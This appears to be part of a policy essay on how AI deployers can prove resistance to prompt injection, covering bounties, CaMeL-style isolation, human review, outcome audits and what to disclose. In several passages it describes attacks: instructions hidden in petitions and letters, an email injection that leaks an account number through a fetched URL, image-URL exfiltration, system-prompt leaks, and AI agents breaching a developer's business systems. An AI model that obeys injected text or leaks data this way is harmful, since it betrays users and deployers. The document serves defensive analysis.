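Bounty programmes usually include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or report people who follow the rules. Without one, *L* in the attacker's calculation can be large enough to deter honest researchers but not criminals, who already intend to break the law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that developers' terms of use discouraged independent testing, partly because researchers who tried a jailbreak could lose their accounts. It asked companies to promise good-faith testers legal protection and access.

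A deployer's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies. The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was passed without a specific defence for such research. It is unclear whether typing a jailbreak into a public chatbot would break the Act, and that uncertainty may deter a cautious researcher. A deployer that builds on someone else's model also needs the developer's agreement, since the developer may block an account that sends hundreds of attacks.

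Researchers and companies can disagree about the rules even when a bounty programme exists. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems under Anthropic's bounty programme. This took 12 hours, according to the headline of *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models.

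Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not its models or customers' conversations with them. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Both accounts appear in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which cites the Washington Post's reporting.

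Outsiders can't settle who broke which rule without a full record of what the agents did. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and thought the researchers had found a serious problem. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic closed the access that day.

The incident illustrates the limits of a bounty's scope, though it is not evidence about prompt injection, because the AI agents broke in without manipulating Claude. According to Anthropic, Cathedral attacked the company's own software for several days without success, then turned to business tools made by other firms. The 12 hours may not include those days. If Anthropic had offered a reward only for breaking its own software, Cathedral could not have claimed it, and Anthropic's data would have been just as exposed.

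Cathedral sells security tools to the US government and to companies, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion. A widely reported break-in at a leading AI developer is probably worth more to such a firm than any bounty on offer. The prospect of publicity can make a bounty better evidence, because it brings in attackers whom the money alone would not attract, but it also gives them a reason to overstate what they found.

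### A bounty for a court or a chatbot

A Brazilian lawyer who tested Galileu by hiding a sentence in a real petition would risk a fine like the one in Parauapebas. A court that wanted outsiders to test its tool would have to give them written permission, a copy of the tool with invented cases, and a clear goal, such as making a summary omit the main argument. Participants would also need to see the summaries and submit revised petitions, because otherwise the court would mostly learn how Galileu handles first attempts.

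The reward would have to reflect what a dishonest litigant could gain. Matching the sum claimed in Parauapebas would be expensive, and even that might be too little if one attack worked in many cases. If a smaller reward of R$50,000 went unclaimed for a year, with several hundred people trying, the court could still say that finding a successful attack probably costs more than that. But lawyers with larger claims could find an attack worthwhile.

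GOV.UK Chat would be cheaper to test, because a reward of a few thousand pounds might exceed the value of most jailbreaks. The reward would need to rise if GDS let the chatbot carry out transactions.

Deployers can also cheat. Ozment lists several ways for the company offering a reward to avoid paying, such as claiming that it already knew about the flaw. He proposes that a trusted third party verify reports and hold the prize money in advance. For a public service, that party could also publish how many people took part, how many attempts they made and how many rewards it paid. The deployer could then keep the wording of a successful attack secret while it worked on a fix, but it could not hide that someone had won.

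## Can design and audits of outcomes prove more than failed attacks?

Bounties, red-team tests and GDS's count of 508 jailbreaks all rely on attacks having failed. A deployer can also produce evidence that doesn't depend on failed attacks. It can limit what the system can do, so that even a fully manipulated model cannot cause serious harm, and let an inspector check the limits. It can also check afterwards whether the system's results were right.

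### Keeping the planner away from the text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers and others published in 2025, is a well-known attempt to design a system that limits what a manipulated model can do. It builds on Willison's idea, summarised in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), of using two models. One plans and operates other software but never reads untrusted text. The other, which cannot operate anything, reads that text.

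Suppose a court clerk asks an assistant to email the registry the hearing date given in a lawyer's letter. The planning model sees the clerk's request but not the letter. It turns the request into a short program:

```
letter = open_file("letter.pdf")
date   = reading_model("find the hearing date", letter)
send_email(to = "registry", body = date)
```

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program line by line. It opens the letter and passes it to the reading model, which can only return text. The interpreter stores the answer as "date" without passing it to the planning model. It also labels each piece of data with its origin. Before sending the email, it checks the labels against rules about which data may go where.

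Suppose the lawyer hid a sentence in the letter telling the assistant to send the whole case file to an outside address. The attack fails however the lawyer words it. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it cannot send email. The planning model can arrange for an email to be sent, but it never receives the sentence, and it finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the letter.

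### What can an inspector check?

An inspector would need to confirm that the letter cannot reach the planning model, that the reading model has no tools, and that every action goes through the interpreter. This requires checking a limited amount of code, whereas a red team faces endless ways to phrase an attack. The rules about data need the closest look, because *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that designers often relax them to keep a system usable.

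*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) used proof-checking software to prove or refute the security of 25 small agent designs. In one, an agent looks up a user's account number, then reads an email and summarises it. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it, which would send the number to the attacker. The control software can prevent this leak by withdrawing the agent's ability to fetch web pages when the agent reads the email.

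In a related design, the agent gives up its ability to send messages too late. It does so only after reading the email and then a secret, so the injection can work in between. Dongol proved that if, no later than the first untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use, the injection cannot reveal anything that the agent's ordinary task would not.

That proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that when the model obeys does not depend on the secret. The deployed software must also match the design, which it would not if the agent carried memories of untrusted text from one session to the next. The proof covers leaks but not other harmful actions, such as deleting a file. Dongol also notes that control software that refused every action would count as secure, so a deployer has to test separately whether the system is still useful.

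Tests alone may not show whether attacks fail because the design blocks them or because the model happens to behave well. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, compared two defences in a small experiment with 30 malicious scenarios. One added warnings to the model's prompt, and the other was a gate that refused high-risk actions unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. Neither defence let an attack through, even when the attacker adapted.

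With the gate, the model tried to take the harmful action in 53% of the adaptive attacks, and the gate stopped it every time. With the warnings, the result depended on the model refusing the harmful action or failing to complete it. The model also completed none of 20 legitimate tasks. Yin concludes that recording zero successful attacks does not guarantee that future attacks will fail. The gate can fail if the confirmations it relies on are forged. In a test of a similar gate that Yin cites, 8.8% of attacks succeeded when a tenth of the confirmations were forged.

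### What does the protection cost?

CaMeL makes a general-purpose assistant much less useful. Two groups measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. In *Kairos* (2026), attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 28.3% of the time, and the agent completed 87.0% of ordinary tasks when not attacked. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time, but the agent completed only 40.4% of the tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an agent with CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

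Both groups were promoting their own defences, and the SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run their test, so they may have overstated the loss of usefulness. The loss may also be smaller with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also reports a substantial loss, but generally a smaller one for the strongest models.

The design also greatly reduces the performance of agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner must anticipate what will appear without seeing it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design by having the planner write a program with branches for many possible screens. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the protection.

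A public body may lose much less. For example, a court tool that takes the same three steps with every petition does not need a model to plan each task, because programmers can write the sequence once. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably safe with current models, but that agents built for one application can be secured.

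### Simpler limits

Their designs follow the rule that untrusted text a model has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The simplest way to follow this rule is to let the model choose only from a fixed list of safe actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and never show the model the results of those actions.

Read-only access is another simple limit. It prevents a manipulated tool from changing records or making payments, but the tool can still leak what it reads if it has any way to send data out. For example, a chatbot's reply might include a web image whose address contains private data. When the user's browser requests the image, it sends that data to the attacker.

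Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose sorting documents by giving each one to a separate copy of the model, which may return only a score or a few fixed fields. Ordinary software then ranks the documents. In their hiring example, a candidate who hides instructions in a CV can raise their own score but not lower anyone else's. A court could sort petitions the same way.

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), which is separate from the British one, recommends similar limits in its advisory guidance, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*. The guidance describes a fictional department building a chatbot for citizens. By design, the chatbot can explain entitlements and direct people to the right service but cannot decide whether anyone is eligible. Its public part runs in a separate security zone from its internal part and uses only information cleared for release. Neither part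 can access live case files.

An auditor could confirm most of this from the system's configuration. The limits would also remain in place if the department changed the model, so the evidence would last longer than a red-team score. By contrast, NCSC-IE's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a hypothetical tax authority whose AI agents can issue refunds. In this scenario, an attacker takes control of the agents, turns off fraud warnings and triggers false refunds on a large scale.

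Fixed checks on a system's output can prevent some leaks. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and attacked it with a program that learned from each reply. Each defence that relied on instructions to the model, or on screening the user's messages, eventually failed when used alone, though one lasted 277 rounds of ten attacks. The only setups that never leaked had a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, and they withstood 15,000 attacks.

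The scoring method partly explains that result, because the researchers counted a leak only if the reply contained the exact text of the secret or another part of the prompt. If the model had encoded the secret, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Still, the result fits the CNJ's view that output checks work better against leaks, which programmers can define in advance, than against bias.

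### The biased summary

In the court example, the lawyer could not make the assistant send the case file to a stranger. But a hidden sentence could still make the reading model return the wrong hearing date. The interpreter would then follow its plan and send that date to the intended registry. Requiring the answer to be a date would not help, because the wrong date would also pass that check.

Foerster and colleagues explain this by distinguishing control flow (which actions run and in what order) from data flow (the values those actions use). Keeping the planner away from untrusted text protects only control flow. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan included dealing with any cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website while still following its plan.

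The problem is worse for a tool that only summarises. It has to read the untrusted text, and the harm comes from what a person does after reading its answer. If a hidden sentence makes the tool leave out a litigant's best argument, it has taken no forbidden action and leaked no secret. NCSC-IE lists biased outputs and compromised decisions among the risks of prompt injection, and its design for the citizens' chatbot relies on caseworkers to keep making the decisions.

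### Does human review work?

A person can approve an AI system's actions or check its conclusions. Approving actions works better when the approval is specific. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. An injection makes the agent send her private data instead, which uses up the approval, so her reply never goes out. If the software records the exact message she approved, the agent can send nothing else.

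Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even careful reviewers can miss data hidden in invisible characters. They base this on how such systems work, not on measurements. Evidence from older automation suggests the concern is justified. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Those with a usually reliable aid that gave no alert for these events responded correctly to 59%.

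Public officials also seldom overrule automated advice. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Some of the categories they left unchanged may have been right, so the figure doesn't prove that the clerks were careless, but it gives little reason to assume that officials check the automated decisions they sign.

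Checking a summary properly means reading the documents, which removes much of the reason for having one. NCSC-IE includes links to the source in its chatbot design, and the CNJ's advice on traceable outputs would also support them. These links mainly make it quicker to check what the summary contains, and help less with finding what it omits.

A deployer could measure its reviewers' performance by planting errors. Airport X-ray machines already sometimes insert an image of a weapon into a picture of a harmless bag to test security staff. A court could test its reviewers with altered summaries of closed cases. If they noticed only 12 out of 40, the court could not reasonably present human review as its main protection.

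### Evidence that the result was right

Election officials have a similar problem, because voters cannot inspect the software in voting machines and tests cannot rule out every flaw. In *Evidence-Based Elections* (2012), Philip Stark and David Wagner criticised the American practice of relying on certified equipment and argued that officials should give evidence that the declared winner really won. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) summarises their proposal as "Evidence = auditability + auditing".

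An audit requires a record that the software cannot change. In elections this is usually a paper ballot that the voter has checked. Appel and Stark (2020) add that officials need convincing evidence that nobody tampered with the ballots before the audit. Officials can then compare a random sample of the ballots with the reported result. In a risk-limiting audit, they keep sampling until the evidence for the reported result is strong enough, or count every ballot by hand. Some American states require such an audit before officials certify an election, according to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), which describes a method Rhode Island used on its 2021 elections.

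Risk-limiting audits can detect and correct counting errors that might have changed the winner, whatever caused them. Verified Voting's *The Role of Risk-Limiting Audits in Evidence-Based Elections* explains that they do not reveal whether anyone hacked the voting system. Similar audits would be just as useful for an AI tool, since they could find a bad decision even if nobody had noticed the attack behind it.

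Software independence makes this possible. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) defines it as the property that an undetected change in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. A court's AI tool could come close to having this property if the court kept every filing in its original form and people could decide the case from the filings alone. It could not have this property if the court kept only the tool's summaries.

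### How to audit an AI tool

Deployers can rerun cases with and without any hidden or suspicious text, as a court could have done with the Parauapebas petition. This takes few enough resources to cover every case, but it misses any manipulation that the software removing the text does not detect.

The other method is for people to redo a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output. This can reveal any kind of manipulation, as well as the tool's own mistakes, which harm people just as much. It costs far more per case, and the results are harder to interpret because people disagree with each other. If two officials would reach different conclusions in 10% of cases, an audit of 300 cases would produce about 30 disagreements even if no one had manipulated the tool.

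Someone therefore has to look in the documents for the cause of each disagreement, preferably without knowing which conclusion involved the tool. The court should draw the sample only after the tool has produced its output, so that nobody can take special care over those cases. Colorado does this for its election audits by rolling ten-sided dice in public to decide which ballots to check.

The methods work well together. Suppose a tool handles 50,000 cases a year, and its output changes noticeably in 500 of them when the court removes suspicious text and reruns the tool. If four of the five successful manipulations are among those 500, officials who read all 500 files have a good chance of finding the four. The random sample then helps them estimate how many manipulations the rerun missed.

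### How many cases are enough?

If auditors redo 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no manipulation, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of all decisions were manipulated. This assumes that they recognise every manipulated decision they examine. If they recognise only 60%, the upper bound rises to about 1.7%.

Even 1% of 50,000 decisions is 500, and a much smaller number could do serious harm. Suppose that attackers manipulated five. The chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is about

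1 − (1 − 300/50,000)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3%.

The table shows the same chance for other numbers.

| Manipulated decisions out of 50,000 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 41% |
| 50 | 26% | 64% | over 99% |
| 500 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

To have a 95% chance of including one of the five, auditors would have to redo about 22,500 decisions, nearly half the total.

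Elections are easier to audit than court decisions because an attacker usually has to change many votes to change the winner. If a candidate wins by 10,000 votes out of 100,000, an attacker who stole the election by switching votes must have switched at least 5,000. If officials compared 300 random ballots with the machine's record of each one, the chance of missing every switched vote would be about one in five million. In a court, even one manipulated decision is a wrong result for the people in that case.

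Auditors can improve their chances by sampling more of the cases that attackers have most reason to manipulate. If the five manipulated decisions were all among the 500 largest claims, a sample of 300 from that group would include at least one of them 99% of the time. Auditors could also select cases with unusual results, or other filings by a lawyer who has already hidden text, since an instruction that works in one filing can work in another.

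This approach depends on guessing attackers' motives correctly. A lawyer who knew that the court checked only the largest claims could hide instructions in smaller ones, so the court should still draw some of the sample at random from all cases. It should also report the two groups separately, because the rate among the largest claims may be very different from the overall rate.

### Who publishes such audits?

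It is unclear whether any public body publishes audits that check an AI tool's outcomes for signs of manipulation. GDS did something similar when it reviewed answers from the GOV.UK Chat app pilot, but it mainly measured their quality. Many bodies may also lack the records such an audit would need. NCSC-IE found that few of the Irish public bodies it surveyed had AI-specific monitoring. Its guidance recommends tracking output quality and keeping logs detailed enough to reconstruct an incident, which would give auditors much of what they need.

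Governments already publish audits of decisions that people make with ordinary software. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions checks a random sample of benefit claims each year and publishes estimates of how much it overpaid and underpaid because of fraud and error. If an AI tool summarised or sorted some of those claims, the checkers could work from the original documents, and the department could publish a separate error rate for the claims the tool handled.

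## What does publication give to attackers?

When the Department for Work and Pensions publishes how much it lost to fraud last year, a fraudster learns almost nothing useful. A list of the false claims its checkers missed, with the reasons, would help a fraudster much more. Deployers of AI systems have to make similar choices about every kind of evidence. Security may be a good reason to withhold a guardrail's exact instructions, but not the number of attacks that got past it.

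### What could an attacker find out anyway?

Secrecy helps only if attackers can't easily discover the secret for themselves.

| What a deployer might reveal | Could an attacker learn it by probing? | How long would it help an attacker? | Would other deployers gain from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a defence exists | Yes, usually from the first refusal | It hardly helps at all | Very little |
| Its general design | Partly | For years, though a sound design gives little away | Yes, they can copy it or point out faults |
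| Exact prompts and thresholds | Often in part, with many attempts | Until the deployer changes them | Little, because their systems differ |
| Working attacks | Yes, with enough skill and time | Until the deployer blocks the attack and its variants, and perhaps longer against other systems | Yes, they can test their own systems |
| Unfixed weaknesses | Sometimes | Until a repair, which may never be complete | Yes, if they have the same weakness |
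| What the deployer did and didn't detect | Mostly not | Until the deployer changes its monitoring | Some, if they use similar monitoring |

Prompts are hard to keep secret. Pliny published Claude Code's prompt on the day of a release, and most of the models in the Brazilian experiment leaked a secret from their prompts. A deployer should expect a determined attacker to get its prompt eventually.

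Attackers also learn by practising. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, an essay from the research organisation TAIRC, cites a 2025 experiment in which CAISI developed new attacks on one set of tasks, then tried them on others. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. CAISI's testers developed the new attacks by working on the target and did not need a leaked document.

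Attackers find it much harder to learn what a deployer noticed than what it blocked. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains why by comparing a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. Once one intruder has fallen into the pit, the others know where it is, but any number can walk past the camera without learning anything. Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, concluded that the case for openness is weaker for surveillance than for most computer defences. In an AI service, a refusal is like the pit because the user sees it, while a silent flag that sends a conversation to a human reviewer is like the camera.

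### The case for openness

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. Anyone can study the RSA method, and its security depends on each user's private key. The key can safely be the only secret because it is random and the user can replace it if it leaks.

Swire adds that hidden traps stop working when attackers can try repeatedly and tell each other what they find. Openness also brings in outside reviewers, such as those who found the flaw in Swiss Post's voting system by reading its code. An opinion article in SC Media argues that defenders who stop publishing attacks give the advantage back to their adversaries.

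A defence that depends on secrecy can also fail without the defender noticing. In the Second World War, the Allies read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine, and invented cover stories to hide how they got the information so that Germany would keep using it. A deployer may likewise not know that its secret prompt has leaked. If it had assumed from the start that attackers knew the prompt, the leak would do much less damage.

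Secrecy also protects the deployer from embarrassment. Swire thought government agencies had strong incentives to keep more information secret than is good for society, because they don't have to compete for customers.

### The case for secrecy

Kerckhoffs's principle works when designers can build a defence that holds even if everyone knows its design. Nobody has yet built one by training or instructing a language model. A model's defences are statistical, so an attacker who knows a guardrail's instructions can practise on a copy until something gets through. The deployer also has no short random key to replace afterwards.

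In Swire's analysis, if defenders have repaired everything they can and a flaw remains, disclosure tells more attackers about it without improving the defence. His example is periods when the best codebreakers could read any cipher, so it made sense to hide the method as well as the key. Prompt injection is similar if the NCSC is right that nobody may ever fully mitigate it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) concluded that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but that disclosing AI research may not, because an adequate defence may not exist.

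Few experiments since 2025 have measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. Nasr and colleagues found that this knowledge raised the attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%, so secrecy stopped some attacks but most succeeded anyway. Their comparison covered a single defence in a laboratory, so the benefit of secrecy to a deployed service could be larger or smaller.

The benefit also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose that knowing the prompt raises the chance of success from 0.5% to 2% per attempt, and that attempts are independent. An attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of success without the prompt, and 35 with it. A program attacking an anonymous chatbot could make the extra 104 attempts in minutes. For a lawyer who files three petitions a year, knowing the prompt would raise the chance of at least one success that year from 1.5%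 to 5.9%. (The rates are only for illustration.)

### How to decide

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) proposed judging each disclosure by how much it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. He named the four combinations of high and low help to each side, and each applies to some information an AI deployer might reveal.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
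|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little | Public domain: publication hardly matters (that a guardrail exists) | Open source: publish (the general design, and limits that ordinary software enforces) |
| Attackers gain a lot | Military: keep it secret (exact thresholds, and the details of what monitoring misses) | Information sharing: tell the defenders who can use it (working attacks and unfixed weaknesses) |

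Whether a fact is safe to publish may depend on the service. Secrecy works best when an attacker gets one try, learns nothing from failing and cannot tell others. GOV.UK Chat, whose design is public but whose prompts are not, meets none of these conditions. Anyone with the app can try repeatedly, see each answer and post a successful trick online, so secrecy about its guardrails will fairly soon stop protecting it.

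Attackers have less chance to learn by trial and error with Galileu, the tool in Brazil's labour courts. A lawyer who hides text in a petition doesn't normally see the tool's summary and risks a fine. However, lawyers can practise on commercial models, and they can learn from each published fine which methods the courts notice. Swire agreed, in a reply on the security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

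Secrecy is therefore likely to work better for the court than for the chatbot, but outsiders are also less able to test the court's tool. The court has good reason to keep its filter settings private, but it has a greater need than the chatbot's deployer to let independent reviewers see them.

Sharing attacks with other defenders may deter attackers. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* reports an argument by Schechter and Michael Smith of Harvard that attackers with a valuable method will avoid organisations known to share attack data, because one report could ruin the method everywhere. Brazilian labour courts use Galileu nationwide, so sharing attacks confidentially with each other could deter anyone hoping to reuse an injection.

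### What does each kind of evidence reveal?

| Evidence | What it can prove | What attackers learn | What the deployer can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | That attacks happen and that the deployer finds some of them | Which methods it notices | Exact wording and details of detection |
| Red-team reports | How often particular attackers succeeded against one version | Which goals and routes are weakest | Working attacks and the location of unfixed flaws |
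| Audit attestation | That the deployer followed its stated controls | Almost nothing | The auditor's detailed evidence |
| Remote attestation | Which software is running | Nothing useful from a hash, but a lot from the full software | Private prompts, if vetted reviewers have examined them |
| Adversarial bounties | Whether people with a known reward and known access succeeded | Participants get practice and may keep what they find | The wording of winning attacks |
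| Design descriptions | That a manipulated model cannot take certain actions | Which attacks are pointless and which might still work | Passwords, keys and detection thresholds |
| Outcome audits | How often results were wrong, whatever the cause | Roughly how likely a wrong result is to come to light | How auditors select suspicious cases |

Design descriptions and outcome audits provide the most proof while helping attackers the least. If ordinary software prevents a tool from sending email, an attacker who reads the code still can't make the tool send email.

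Random sampling also works when everyone knows about it. Suppose a court announces that it will randomly select 300 of its 50,000 decisions for an outcome audit. A dishonest lawyer learns that each decision has a 0.6% chance of selection, but cannot know which ones will be selected. The random draw has the same role as Kerckhoffs's key. A 0.6% chance may not deter the lawyer much, so the court should also check suspicious cases and keep its criteria for choosing them private.

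Red-team reports are harder to publish safely because the transcripts that would best convince an expert are also the easiest for attackers to reuse. Publishing them can also harm other deployers, since the attacks that beat the strongest model in Gray Swan's contest often worked on all the other models. But a deployer can publish the facts that make a red-team result convincing without publishing the attacks themselves.

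### Waiting for a fix

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately, then publishes the flaw once it is fixed or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. Research on such flaws suggests that immediate publication changes when attacks happen more than how many there are. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that were made public immediately with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more of the potential targets. According to an LSE blog post about this research, the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on the fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. The researchers took the earlier end as a sign that defenders had responded faster.

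A repair can draw attention to a flaw. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure* found that flaws with published repairs attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or published flaws without a repair. When the researchers accounted for timing, they found that repairing a known flaw reduced attacks on it, though attacks gradually rose again.

PentesterLab (2026) describes how some software maintainers hid security fixes among unrelated changes to give users time to update. This worked reasonably well because people have limited attention. AI agents can read thousands of changed lines quickly, so the trick probably gives users less time now.

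A deployer that waits to publish an attack on a language model until it has fixed the problem may wait forever, because blocking one phrasing may leave others that work. Setting a publication date in advance avoids this. The deployer could announce a serious successful attack and its consequences immediately, describe the general type of attack after 90 days even if the repair is incomplete, and show the exact wording only to vetted reviewers. The TAIRC essay similarly proposes a public report and a restricted technical record, but holds that the public report must not conceal a serious failure. Otherwise, deployers could use the restricted record to hide bad results.

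The delay must also end before the evidence is deleted. GDS deletes GOV.UK Chat conversations after 12 months, so a promise to let reviewers examine them in two years would be worthless unless GDS kept a copy.

### Publishing totals and restricting the rest

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, explained in October 2026 how it had decided what to publish about jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave the models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%.

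MLCommons published an overall grade for each model and the change in its unsafe responses under attack. It broke down results by category of harm and type of jailbreak only for all the models combined. It withheld the attack prompts, the code that produced them, the names of the specific jailbreaks, and the automated judge's prompts and thresholds.

Two of its reasons apply to any deployer. Published attacks could help people misuse the models, and developers could train their models on those attacks, improving the models' scores without making them any harder to manipulate. The second reason would apply even if every prompt were harmless. A company that sells guardrails to a government department could tune its product to a red team's attack list in the same way.

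MLCommons treated publication as irreversible and judged each item by its worst realistic harm. This caution suits open-weight models particularly well, since nobody can repair all the copies. For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results for all models combined. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish each model's results later, because child-safety experts said organisations working on the problem would find them valuable.

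Doubts about accuracy were another reason to wait. The automated judge tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, and each category contained only 24 original requests. A member suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed, but it could not yet calculate them properly. A deployer with equally uncertain figures could sensibly delay publication too, as long as it said when it expected better ones.

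Totals leave out information that some readers need. A mental health charity choosing a model can't tell from the benchmark which one most often gives unsafe answers about self-harm. Publishing only a single average across all the models would have been even less useful, because under attack the smaller models' rate of unsafe responses rose by about 21 percentage points on average, while three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses.

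MLCommons keeps the complete records and offers authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to them. These reviewers see the sensitive evidence in full, while the public gets their verdict and a summary. So far, a member of the MLCommons consortium has reviewed the attack code under this arrangement. A review by an outside organisation would be more convincing.

### What is a verdict worth without its evidence?

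In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a large exercise in controlled access. METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, not manipulation, but the public had to judge the verdict as it would judge one from reviewers who had read a deployer's attack records.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

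Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

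Readers still have some reason to believe METR, because it was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

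But outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read the same documents and estimated 1.3. Readers therefore learn a lot from the report only if they trust METR's judgment.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, which is partly a commercial reason. Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats stopping attackers and beating competitors as separate motives for secrecy. The two can overlap, since faster progress elsewhere might also be dangerous. A deployer should still state which motive applies to each omission, because hiding a guardrail's instructions from attackers is easier to justify than hiding its failure rate from customers.

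Reviewers with full access are best placed to judge whether such secrecy is justified, but they don't always do so. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic report from February 2026, METR stated that it had not reviewed whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate. But when it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and discussed the redactions. A contract for controlled access should require the reviewer to judge whether the secrecy is justified.

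The choice of reviewer matters too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. A reviewer also needs to have the right to publish an unwelcome conclusion, as METR did.

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. Such committees can formally call for documents but have few practical ways to force a foreign company to hand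 them over.

### Who can challenge a public body's secrecy?

Freedom of information laws give the public a stronger position against government deployers, because an independent regulator or judge can read the withheld material and order its release.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has no exemption specifically for AI security. To withhold a red-team report on GOV.UK Chat, GDS could argue that releasing it would be likely to hinder the prevention of crime or harm someone's commercial interests, or that national security requires secrecy. In each case, it would have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. In *Hogan and Oxford City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal held that a public body relying on likely harm must show that the harm would be real and that disclosure would cause it.

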